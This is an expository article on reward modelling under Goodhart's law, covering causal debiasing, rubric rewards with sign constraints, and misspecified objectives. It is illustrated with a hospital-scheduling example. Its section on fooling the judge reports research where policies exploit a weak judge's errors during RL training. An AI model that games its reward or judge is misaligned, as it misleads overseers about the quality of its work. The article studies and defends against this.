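Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that diminishing returns can also limit the damage when a system is unsure what people value. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises it. Armstrong imagines a robot that can stand on a left or a right square. It assigns a 50.1% probability that only turns spent on the left have value, and 49.9% that only turns spent on the right do. If every valuable turn is worth the same, the robot maximises expected value by standing on the left for ever.

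Armstrong then makes each further turn on a square worth slightly less than the one before. The best policy now keeps returning to both squares for any nonzero probabilities, as long as the robot discounts the future. He suggests that people fear extreme outcomes because they know their values have diminishing returns. For example, doubling the friendship in the universe would not make up for losing all the fun.

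A hospital with 100 operating slots might be 51% confident that it should help the sickest patients and 49% confident that it should help those who have waited longest. Suppose the two groups do not overlap. If value is proportional to the number of patients treated in each group, all 100 slots go to the sickest. If value grows with the square root of that number, the best split is 52 to 48. The choice of curve matters more when the hospital is more confident. At 90% confidence, the square root gives a split of 99 to 1, and a logarithm gives 90 to 10.

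A commenter on Armstrong's post objects that it is hard to infer how fast returns diminish, and that slowly diminishing functions may dominate the average. The same problem arises in the hospital example if both views get equal weight, with a square root for the sickest and a straight line for the longest waiters. Treating 100 patients is then worth 10 on the first view and 100 on the second, so the longest waiters get practically every slot. Armstrong replies that the functions should be rescaled. If treating 100 patients is worth 1 on each view, the sickest get 25 slots and the longest waiters get 75. This is less extreme, but it depends on a common scale that comparisons between patients cannot provide.

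The argument also requires the true value function to be among the candidates. If neither of the hospital's views includes care after surgery, diminishing returns on the number of operations will not lead the hospital to reserve any nurses for it. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* accepts that the problem will always remain if key variables are missing, and quotes Stuart Russell's observation that optimisers tend to push the variables left out of their objective to extremes. One response is to list many more candidates. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* starts from 1,005 variables that people might care about, and argues that ordinary expected value maximisation can work if it takes all the uncertainty into account.

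That uncertainty has to be realistic. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* points out that Bayesian probabilities are not always calibrated, so claims given a 10% chance may not come true 10% of the time. The hospital can reduce its uncertainty by asking doctors and patients more questions, which Armstrong's robot cannot do. Rohin Shah comments on Armstrong's post that a system that can still learn about the true values almost always does worse by settling on its current best guess.

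Measurement errors remain even if the hospital has the right variables and curves. In the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a commenter who defends parts of Armstrong's approach agrees that it cannot fully fix two problems: choosing the highest measured value tends to select overestimates, and a measure that works in ordinary cases can fail in extreme ones. If some clinics exaggerate how ill their patients are, a concave severity curve reduces what they gain at the top of the scale, but their patients still move up the list.

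## How is causal structure built in?

Monotonicity and smoothness limit how the score responds to a feature, but some features, such as the length of a referral letter, should not affect the score at all. If letter length is a separate input, the hospital can leave it out. Researchers cannot remove response length from a reward model's input this way, because the input is the whole response. They therefore begin with a diagram of what causes people's judgements.

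### A causal diagram of preference labels

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues use a diagram with four main variables and arrows from causes to effects. T is the prompt and response together, R is the response's true reward, L is the label that records which response a person chose, and Z is a spurious factor such as length. The merits of the response determine R, and R affects L. A direct arrow from Z to L represents bias in the judgements. A model trained only to predict L will use both the merits of the response and Z.

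Z also influences part of T, such as the amount of padding. A score is counterfactually invariant to Z exactly when it depends only on the part of T that Z does not influence.

Nobody can observe what a 100-word response would have been at 50 words, so Wang and colleagues derive a condition they can check. In their diagram, the part of T that Z does not influence is statistically independent of Z, so any score that depends only on that part is also independent of Z. When Z is length, long responses as a group must have the same distribution of scores as short ones.

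A model can meet this condition without being invariant. Suppose half the hospital's patients with long letters are over 60, and so are half of those with short letters. A model gives 1 point to older patients with long letters and younger patients with short ones, and 0 to everyone else. Half the patients in each letter-length group score 1, so the score is independent of length. Yet changing the length of any patient's letter would change their score.

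The condition is necessary only if the diagram is right. Suppose half the patients are very ill, and doctors write long letters about 80% of them but only 20% of the others. A model that gives very ill patients 1 point and the others 0 ignores the letters. Its average score is still 0.8 among patients with long letters and 0.2 among those with short ones. Forcing the two groups' scores to match would make the model worse.

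Wang and colleagues impose independence as a soft constraint. They sort responses into bins by length and penalise the difference between the score distributions of each pair of bins, measured by maximum mean discrepancy. The unconditional version compares all responses, while the conditional version compares chosen responses only with chosen ones and rejected only with rejected. The conditional version helps with the referral letters because, if people nearly always choose the sicker patient, chosen patients will score about 1 whatever the length of their letters. But the diagram does not imply this conditional independence. If judges favour long letters, a patient with a short letter has to be sicker to be chosen, so a good model should give higher scores to chosen patients with short letters than to chosen patients with long ones.

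### What the penalty achieved

To test the penalty on sycophancy, Wang and colleagues created a bias by adding "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response 80% of the time and to the rejected one 20% of the time. They then trained language models on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this share to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.8%.

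The gap between the two versions probably comes from how the phrase was added. It was added after the correct response was known, so correctness predicts the phrase just as severity predicts letter length. The unconditional penalty therefore also increases when a score tracks correctness.

The measure may exaggerate the improvement. If each response independently had a 97% chance of containing the phrase, that would be enough to produce the 19.8% figure.

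Wang and colleagues graph their results for length. Both versions had higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty, and a stronger penalty moved shorter responses up the ranking.

They also trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which all positive reviews were linked to one concept, such as food. On restaurant reviews that mentioned price, the conditional penalty cut a measure of bias from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy from 71% to 99%. On film reviews, it reduced bias but lowered average accuracy from 74% to 58% for reviews that contained one of the tracked concepts. A model that is close to guessing has little bias, so this reduction means little. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy to 88% but removed less of the bias.

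A fourth experiment tested for discrimination by age, race and gender. Wang and colleagues sorted the training data into 60 demographic bins and measured how much these attributes changed the trained model's decisions. The average effect was 0.121 with an ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one.

Two groups with rival methods have since tested the penalty. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, separate the parts of a response's internal representation that vary with a named attribute from the parts that do not, and train the reward model only on the parts that do not. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the representation into two parts without naming any attribute. The reward depends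 on one part, and training removes anything that predicts people's choices from the other.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | Wang and colleagues' penalty | Testers' own method | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, penalty on length | 67.9% | 69.3% | 70.1% | Yang and colleagues |
| Same, unfamiliar datasets | 83.0% | 83.6% | 85.6% | Yang and colleagues |
| Dialogue with a planted phrase | 59.2% | 67.1% | 70.6% | Yang and colleagues |
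| Same, unfamiliar datasets | 53.9% | 57.9% | 61.2% | Yang and colleagues |
| Planted agreement, worst case | 47% | 54% | 63% | Ng and colleagues |
| Shoe reviews with a planted concept, worst case | 31% | 34% | 60% | Ng and colleagues |

Each figure is the share of pairs in which the model scored the better response higher. The penalty helped in every row, though only slightly for length. On the shoe reviews, the model with the penalty still did worse than random scores (49%). The testers had an interest in their own methods doing better, so the comparison with an ordinary reward model is more trustworthy than the comparison with those methods.

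In Yang and colleagues' dialogue data, the planted phrase predicts people's choices, and nobody tells the learner that it is not a reason for them. It is therefore not obvious how their method learns to discount the phrase. Part of the answer seems to be that training also limits how much information each part of the representation can carry. Without those limits, accuracy on the planted-phrase test fell from 70.6% to 46.0%.

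### Editing one attribute at a time

A builder may find it easier to list the reasons for a good score than to anticipate every spurious attribute. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, build a method called Crome on this idea. It creates extra training data in four steps:

1. A language model names the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
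2. The language model rewrites existing answers, making a weaker answer better on one attribute or a stronger answer worse on one. The better version in each pair gets the label "preferred".
3. Crome attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. For example, a long and a short answer about tax are equally useless to someone who asks how to bake bread, so length should earn nothing.
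4. Crome keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The reward model then trains on the original and new pairs together. For a tie in which the two scores differ by Δ, the loss is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where σ is the sigmoid. This is smallest when the scores are equal, at 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The rewritten pairs work as a soft direction constraint, because they teach the model that more accuracy raises the score.

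Rewriting an answer to change one attribute usually changes others too. A clearer answer may also be longer, so the pair could teach the model to reward length. Crome therefore reuses the rewritten pairs with unrelated questions and labels them as ties. Srivastava and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the error from training on such edits grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. But the proof assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. This assumption fails for the letters, because greater severity makes them longer.

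Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They used three base models and two types of reward model, and compared Crome with RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs. Crome's average accuracy was higher in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points. In the best case, it scored 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for an ordinary reward model. The largest gains were in safety and reasoning. Crome scored below RRM in five of the six comparisons on chat questions and in three of the six on harder chat questions.

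The benchmark reWordBench changes the wording of such pairs while preserving their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Its creators had not released it, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it with the creators' help. Crome performed better on 21 of 23 kinds of change with one base model, with an overall gain of up to 9.1%.

Some of these gains may come from knowledge in the language model that writes the new pairs, which was Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main tests. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote them instead, Crome scored 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench, compared with 80.6% and 60.0% for an ordinary reward model. The gain on RewardBench was about two-thirds as large as with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

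### Overcorrecting for length

Attempts to remove a bias can create the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems, each with a wrong answer and a correct answer that was either concise or wordy. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the wrong answers 184 and the wordy correct answers 477. An older model favoured wordy answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy.

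Fein and colleagues corrected both errors by changing the models' internal activations. They took the difference between the average activations for wordy and concise correct answers, and removed that direction from every activation. In the older model, the correlation between reward and length on other data fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The approach failed for agreement with users because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones.

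*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports a similar problem with two earlier corrections for length, which often improved accuracy where the better response was shorter but reduced it where the better response was longer. The paper's own method, which changes selected neurons, avoided this trade-off for length. But when it targeted the number of paragraphs, it reduced accuracy on the pairs it was supposed to help.

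### Directions on the arrows

A causal diagram can also include direction constraints. Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2005) add them to Bayesian networks in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*. A variable's parents in such a network are those with arrows pointing to it, and a table gives the variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

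X has a positive monotone influence on Y if, with Y's other parents fixed, raising X never raises the chance that Y is at or below any given level. Suppose X is how long patients wait and Y is how ill they become. After a short wait, 50% are mildly ill, 30% moderately and 20% severely. After a long wait, the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. The influence is positive because the share of mild cases falls from 50% to 30% and the share of mild or moderate cases falls from 80% to 70%. If the shares after a long wait were instead 30%, 55% and 15%, average severity would still rise, but the constraint would fail because the share of mild or moderate cases would rise from 80% to 85%.

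Altendorf and colleagues fit the tables to data with a penalty for violating the constraints, and increase the penalty until the tables satisfy them. If the data contradict a required direction, the best permitted table is usually one where the child doesn't depend on the parent, much as a sign constraint sets a weight to zero. They also tried requiring each step in a parent's value to have at least a small effect. This sometimes helped when there was little data but slowed improvement as data accumulated.

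Researchers drew networks for five datasets from common knowledge and published research, without looking at the data, and trained them on 1 to 50 examples. At nearly all sample sizes, the networks with monotonicity constraints were about as accurate as unconstrained networks with the same arrows, or more accurate. With very few examples, the two often tied, and both usually beat a standard network that ignored domain knowledge. Much of the benefit with few examples therefore seems to have come from knowing which variables influence which, and less from knowing whether each influence is positive or negative.

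Altendorf and colleagues had expected survival after breast cancer surgery to fall with age, but in the data it was high for both younger and older patients. Always predicting the most common outcome did better than their networks on this data. They also had to drop five other datasets because some variables had 8 to 11 parents. The table for one variable with ten parents, each with three levels, has 59,049 rows.

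### When one feature causes another

One of the networks predicts whether buyers will find a car acceptable. Safety makes a car more acceptable, but it also raises the price, which makes the car less acceptable. A safer car is always at least as acceptable as a less safe one at the same price, but if the price can change, the overall effect of more safety could be to make the car more or less acceptable.

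The rule that a longer wait should never count against a patient is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the hospital's score is 0.02 per week waited plus 0.05 per point of expected benefit from surgery, and that a certain illness reduces the benefit by 0.6 points a week. With benefit fixed, the score rises by 0.02 a week, so the model is monotone in waiting time. But a patient with this illness also loses 0.03 a week from the declining benefit, so their score falls by 0.01 a week and they will drop down the list if they wait long enough.

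The hospital's rule could mean two things. It could mean that when two patients have equal prospects, the one who has waited longer should go first, which the model already satisfies. Or it could mean that being made to wait should never lower a patient's priority, which requires a weight on waiting of at least 0.03. To set that weight, the hospital needs to know how fast patients deteriorate, which it cannot learn from comparisons between patients.

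Invariance also has two versions. Suppose the hospital decides that age must not affect the score, and that each point of severity adds 0.01. If it changes only the age in a patient's record, the score stays the same, so the model meets the first version. The second, counterfactual invariance, requires the score to be the same as it would have been if the patient were actually a different age. If being 80 instead of 50 makes a patient's illness 20 points more severe, the score differs by 0.2 and the model fails this requirement.

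To pass, the hospital would have to subtract the severity that age explains. An 80-year-old with severity 70 would then tie with a 50-year-old with severity 50, and age would affect the score directly. When age makes people sicker, no score that always rises with severity can satisfy both versions. For letter length, the two versions give the same result, because a longer letter changes nothing else about the patient.

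### Who decides what is spurious?

Treating an attribute as spurious in a causal diagram is a value judgement. The discrimination test that Wang and colleagues used includes questions about whether a patient of a given age, race and gender should have priority for a kidney transplant, and it counts any effect of age as discrimination. Yet participants in Freedman and colleagues' study named age more often than any other attribute as a proper criterion for allocating kidneys. Wang and colleagues note that by "true" causes they mean what the user believes to be true.

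Srivastava and colleagues offer a more empirical criterion. They assume that the link between real reasons and rewards stays the same when the judges or the source of answers change, whereas spurious correlations could change. The hospital could apply this criterion by collecting judgements in several regions and looking for features whose influence varies between them.

A stable factor is not necessarily morally relevant, though. Ng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a learner can recover the factors that all judges share. These shared factors are the real reasons only if every judge relies on all the real reasons and no spurious factor influences everyone. They point out that the learner could not distinguish a spurious factor that every judge used from a real one. If all the hospital's respondents favoured patients with well-written letters, the method would keep writing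 quality as a factor. It would drop age if even one respondent ignored it, whether or not age ought to count.

A more modest reply accepts that the choice is moral and states it precisely. Fein and colleagues require only that, when correctness is fixed, wordiness should not make a model prefer a wrong answer. Few people would object to that, whereas a broader rule that long answers must score the same as short ones would also penalise answers that are long because they are thorough.

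Crome uses a language model to choose the attributes, and the model may choose badly. *C2* (2026) reports that a reward model became less accurate when it used criteria it had written itself. People can check the attributes before training starts, and the hospital could ask its doctors and patients to strike out any they would not accept as a reason for treating one person before another.

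## Do direction constraints work on the rewards that train language models?

Crome teaches a reward model which attributes are good by adding training pairs, which doesn't guarantee that the finished model's reward rises with those attributes. A builder who wants that guarantee can score each attribute separately and add up the scores. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write such a reward as a weighted sum with one term per rubric criterion. The builder can fix each criterion's direction by restricting the sign of its weight, as the hospital does with severity.

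In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a large reward of this kind and fitted it with and without sign constraints.

### From a constitution to 329 items

The rubric is based on Claude's constitution, a long document published by the AI company Anthropic about how its language model should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 divided the document into sections and turned the behaviours in each into rubric items. Each item has a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale with a description of each level, and notes for the grader. One item, for example, scores from 0 to 2 how far a clever argument moves a model towards doing something it must never do. The finished rubric has 329 items, about 60% of which concern avoiding harm or being helpful.

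Gaebler and colleagues required each item to be monotone, meaning that a higher score always indicates more of the behaviour. If one item instead rated feedback on an essay from −2 (much too harsh) to 2 (much too soft), the best value would be 0, but a weighted sum could only reward one end of the scale or the other. With separate items for excessive harshness and excessive softness, a weight of −1 on each gives balanced feedback 0 and either extreme −2. Splitting the item therefore lets a model with fixed signs represent a single-peaked judgement, as long as the builder knows where the peak is. For a similar reason, Gaebler and colleagues replaced an item on political balance with one item for left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments. The pair can distinguish a response that develops both sides from one that develops neither.

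Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, had to be measured differently. The first version of the item looked for signs such as praise, but praise can be deserved. In the revised version, the grader gets a new response to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. It then scores how much closer the original response's judgement was to that opinion than the new one's. Movement away from the opinion counts under a separate item, "performative independence".

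### Weights from rankings

Many of the 329 items rarely apply to the prompts in the experiments. Gaebler and colleagues kept 89, mostly items whose scores varied at least as much as those of a yes-or-no item that applies 10% of the time. They then used three language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each of which graded the items, ranked the responses and was later trained on the result.

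Each prompt had a pool of deliberately varied responses. For sycophancy, the pool contained five pieces of feedback on the same text, one for each rating from 1 to 5. The model read the whole constitution, picked the response that fitted it best, then picked the best of the rest, and so on. This gave about 800 rankings per model.

The weights came from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. At each step, the chance of picking a remaining response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the model picks the first with probability 0.67 and then the second with probability 0.73, so the full ranking has a probability of 0.49.

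Gaebler and colleagues took new prompts, selected the response with the highest reward from each pool, and fine-tuned the language model to imitate the selected responses.

### What the sign constraint changed

The models were given the constitution, which discourages sycophancy, when they ranked the responses. The fitted weight on sycophancy was still positive for Gemma, though it was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. In an ordinary reward model, Gemma's tendency to favor sycophancy would have been hidden among billions of parameters, but here it is visible in the list of weights.

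Gaebler and colleagues first corrected it by subtracting a penalty from the reward. With a fixed pool, a larger penalty can never select a more sycophantic response, as measured by the penalised score. Let r be the reward without the penalty and g the penalised score. Suppose that response y wins when the penalty has strength b, and y′ wins when it has a greater strength b′. Then

r(y) − b g(y) ≥ r(y′) − b g(y′)

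r(y′) − b′ g(y′) ≥ r(y) − b′ g(y)

Adding the two lines gives (b′ − b)(g(y) − g(y′)) ≥ 0, so g(y′) is no higher than g(y).

The algebra covers only the selected examples, and the language model could still have learned something else from them. To check, Gaebler and colleagues asked the trained models to rate the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. The gap between the two ratings shrank in all three models as the penalty grew. It also shrank for written arguments, although the training texts were poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained even with the strongest penalty, partly because the grader's scores were noisy.

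Other weights worked similarly. Raising the reward for conservative arguments and lowering it for liberal ones made answers more conservative, including on seven groups of topics left out of training. Raising the reward for helpfulness made responses more helpful but also more harmful. This trade-off was to be expected, because Gaebler and colleagues had chosen prompts where the more helpful of two responses was less safe.

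The sign-constrained version applies the same idea to nearly every item. It requires weights of zero or more for desirable behaviours and zero or less for undesirable ones, and leaves only the two items on political arguments unconstrained. Gaebler and colleagues refitted the weights to the same rankings and repeated their analyses, with qualitatively similar results. On prompts that set helpfulness against harm, the constrained reward's rankings had correlations with those of existing neural reward models of 0.69 to 0.91 for Gemma and Qwen, and 0.37 to 0.50 for GPT-OSS. The unconstrained reward had similar correlations. Scores on a general knowledge test also varied little.

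The constraint therefore did little harm in these tests, but it also made little visible difference. One reason may be that it only removes a wrong incentive. It probably set the weight on sycophancy to zero, so Gemma's reward would no longer favour sycophancy but would not penalise it either. Reducing the behaviour further would still require a penalty.

A weight can also have a sign that looks wrong without reflecting a bias, because it describes an item's effect when the other 88 scores stay fixed. For example, Gemma may have favored tact, which often accompanies sycophancy and which the other items may measure badly. The constraint would then also remove some of the credit for tact.

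### The gender-bias test

Gaebler and colleagues also tested whether the constraints would keep out a bias they had planted in the data. A language model read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs. Women held at least 90% of the positions in one occupation and at most 10% in the other. The researchers varied the name and pronouns, then corrupted the preference data by reversing, with probability q, each preference that went against the gender stereotype. At q = 1, every preference favoured the stereotypical job.

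They gave the corrupted data to ordinary neural reward models and to rubric models with and without sign constraints, then trained language models on the responses each one selected. Stereotypical recommendations rose substantially as q increased with neural reward models, but changed little with either kind of rubric model. The same pattern appeared when the trained language models recommended films, which they had not been trained to do.

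The constrained and unconstrained rubric models did about equally well, so the sign constraints cannot explain the protection. Gaebler and colleagues attribute it to the choice of features. The rubric has an item for treating people differently by gender, but it doesn't record which gender benefits, so no weight on it, positive or negative, can directly express a preference for giving women the jobs that women usually hold. That bias could enter only through other items that correlated with it. As in Altendorf and colleagues' smallest samples, the choice of variables seems to have mattered more than constraining their directions.

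The comparison with neural models probably overstates the rubric model's protection against bias. The rubric model was refitted on 200 job preferences and about 600 uncorrupted rankings from the other experiments, while the neural models were fine-tuned on 400 job preferences alone. The clean rankings would have diluted the bias in any model. The two rubric models used the same data, so the comparison between them is unaffected. But this test was unlikely to show a benefit from sign constraints, because they can only block a bias that has its own rubric item, as sycophancy does.

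### When the language model learns to fool the judge

In all these experiments, the reward was applied to responses that had already been written. Most reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the language model writes new responses throughout training and the reward scores them. The model can then find responses that score well only because the judge makes mistakes. Gaebler and colleagues leave open how well their reward would work in this setting.

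Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a similar kind of reward in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own list of criteria. A language model judged whether the answer met each one, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. All the weights were positive, so the reward satisfied its sign constraints from the start.

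They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they checked both against a panel of three frontier models. They looked at the criteria for which the language model had newly gained credit, and counted the credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

With the weak judge, the share of wrong credit rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The judge's scores kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, performance peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the share of wrong credit stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

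Both judges gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, and accepted related points in place of the right ones. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes. A sign constraint does not prevent them, because it guarantees only that a higher score from the judge raises the reward.

Judge quality varies widely between models. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the panel on Qwen2.5-7B's responses. GPT-OSS-20B, one of Gaebler and colleagues' three graders, agreed with the panel on about 90% of criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62% of the medical criteria, and in almost all its errors it gave credit where the panel gave none.

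Builders have several partial defences. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training. They show the language model the criteria, sample its responses, and measure how much less likely it is to write those responses without seeing the criteria. In every run, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step, so that the list the language model optimises keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge so that researchers can see when a model starts to exploit them.

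### Correct signs, uneven scales

A reward can also rank responses wrongly even when every sign is right and the judge can tell which criteria each response meets. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, trace this problem to judges that are more decisive on some criteria than on others. They define the judge's score on a criterion as the log odds it gives to "yes" over "no", and the criterion's gain as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that do not.

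Suppose a judge scores responses on three equally important criteria. It has low confidence on the first two and gives 2 if a response meets the criterion and −2 if it doesn't. It has high confidence on the third and gives 10 or −10. Response X meets the first two criteria and response Y meets only the third. X should rank higher because it meets more criteria, but its scores add up to −6 and Y's add up to 6.

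Fan and colleagues split the difference in average score between two responses into three parts:

difference = base signal + imbalance + residual

The base signal is what the difference would be if every criterion had the same gain. In the example, the gains are 4, 4 and 20, which average 9.33. X meets one more of the three criteria than Y, so its base signal is 9.33 / 3, or about 3.1. The imbalance compares the gains of the criteria that only X meets with those that only Y meets, and is −7.1. The residual covers departures from the judge's typical scores and is zero here. The three terms add up to −4, so Y wins.

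With Mistral-7B as the judge, the scores put 99.0% of pairs in the right order when the imbalance favoured the better response, but only 86.4% when it favoured the worse one. Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale all the criteria to the same gain, but the share of groups of responses in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This is partly because rescaling magnifies noise. If the judge's scores are typically off by 2, dividing by a gain of 20 reduces the error to 0.1, but dividing by a gain of 4 leaves it at 0.5.

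Their alternative is to clip extreme scores. For each group of responses, they find the centre of the low scores and the centre of the high scores, and move any score outside that range to the nearest end. If the range in the example is −3 to 3, X gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and Y gets −2 − 2 + 3 = −1, so X correctly ranks above Y. Like the log-sigmoid transformation, clipping limits how much one very high score can raise the total, but it applies to each criterion separately.

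Clipping raised the share of groups in exactly the right order from 75.3% to 77.2% on this dataset. Replacing Mistral-7B with a stronger judge raised it to 84.9% without any clipping. Clipping made a larger difference in on-policy training. The average score on a writing benchmark rose from 43.3 to 45.8 after training on raw scores and to 52.2 after training on clipped scores, with little variation across three runs. However, on held-out data with the stronger judge and equal weights, clipped scores did slightly worse than raw ones (81.0% against 81.6%).

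This is a version of the common-scale problem that Timonin raised for Choquet integrals. Monotonicity requires only that the total rise with each score, so it permits any exchange rate between criteria. Fitting the weights to rankings, as Gaebler and colleagues do, should help, because a criterion on which the judge is hesitant can receive a larger weight. In Fan and colleagues' tests, learned weights improved results in nine of ten settings. Weights that the benchmark's designers set by importance lowered accuracy in four of the ten settings and left it unchanged in two. A builder who constrains the signs of the weights and then sets their sizes by hand therefore risks losing accuracy.

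### What the list leaves out

Even when the judge never errs, the scales are fair and every sign is correct, optimising a reward can make people worse off if its list of attributes is incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. A machine maximises a reward that rises with every attribute on its list but omits the rest.

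Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles, every attribute missing from the list ends up at its lowest possible level. If an unlisted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase a listed attribute and obtain a higher reward, so the optimisation would not have settled.

Their own example is a system that recommends content, but the same arithmetic works for a hospital. Suppose the hospital values operations, short waits, aftercare and staff welfare equally. None can fall below 0, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. A planning system receives a reward for operations and short waits only:

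| Stage | Operations | Short waits | Aftercare | Staff welfare | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout. True value rises at first, because operations and waits needed attention, and then falls below its starting level. Someone who checked only at the midpoint would conclude that the reward worked well.

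In this example, the loss is limited because aftercare and staff welfare cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the loss is unlimited. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some unlisted attribute must be able to fall very low. Diminishing returns can help create the first condition, because each further sacrifice of one attribute for another then gains less and loses more. Armstrong found that diminishing returns protect against uncertainty about values when the true value function is among the candidates. But when the reward leaves out an attribute entirely, diminishing returns can guarantee that optimisation eventually does harm.

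Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to forbid the machine from changing anything that is not on the list. In the hospital example, aftercare and staff welfare would then stay at 6, operations and waits could rise to 3.7 each, and true value would reach 19.5. But it is hard to hold unlisted things constant. The second is to revise the list regularly to contain what people currently care about most. The hospital would start with operations and waits, and stop the machine once all four attributes were at 5, because true value cannot rise above 20. This remedy is guaranteed to work only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the list, and does not waste resources.

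*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends this model and finds conditions under which optimisation is catastrophic even when the machine's objective includes every attribute people care about.

Mahmoud and colleagues observed what looks like the effect of an incomplete list of criteria. The panel compared the original model with the one trained on medical questions using the stronger judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

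The content of the criteria may explain this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that check whether an answer contains something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. Adding a sentence can never make an answer fail a criterion of the first kind, so longer answers have an advantage. During training, answers became longer and made more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They suggest adding criteria for what an answer should avoid, but note that it is much harder to list the ways an answer can go wrong than the facts it should contain.

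Language models may also be poor at writing the lists. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses, many chosen because the worse response looked more impressive. They report a 27% gap in accuracy between judging with expert-written criteria and judging with model-written ones. The models handled explicit instructions well but missed unstated requirements, such as places to rest on a walking tour for elderly people. These criteria were specific to each prompt, so the gap may be smaller for a general rubric based on a detailed constitution.

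Gaebler and colleagues' rubric is broader than the lists in either study, and it includes many items for undesirable behaviour, such as overstating certainty. But their reward uses only 89 of the 329 items, and they dropped most of the other 240 because those behaviours rarely varied among the candidate responses. In on-policy training, the language model would write its own responses, and some of the dropped behaviours could start to vary. The reward would not account for them, whatever the signs of its weights.

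## Does a value model move the right way when it receives new feedback?

A model with a positive weight on severity can still violate monotonicity in feedback, because a judgement that A is better than B can lower A's score or raise B's.

### When a vote for an option lowers its score

In Fageot and colleagues' original example, A is (1, 0), B is (2, 0) and C is (0, 1). The first number could be how severe a patient's condition is, and the second how long they have waited. The score is β₁ times the first number plus β₂ times the second.

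Suppose the learner has no data except one judgement, that A is better than B. It minimises

½(β₁² + β₂²) + log(1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

where the first term keeps the weights small and the second is the Bradley–Terry misfit. The gap between A and B is −β₁, so the learner lowers β₁ and stops at −0.40. A's score falls from 0 to −0.40, B's falls to −0.80 and C's stays at 0. A has won its only comparison and now ranks below C, which nobody has compared with anything.

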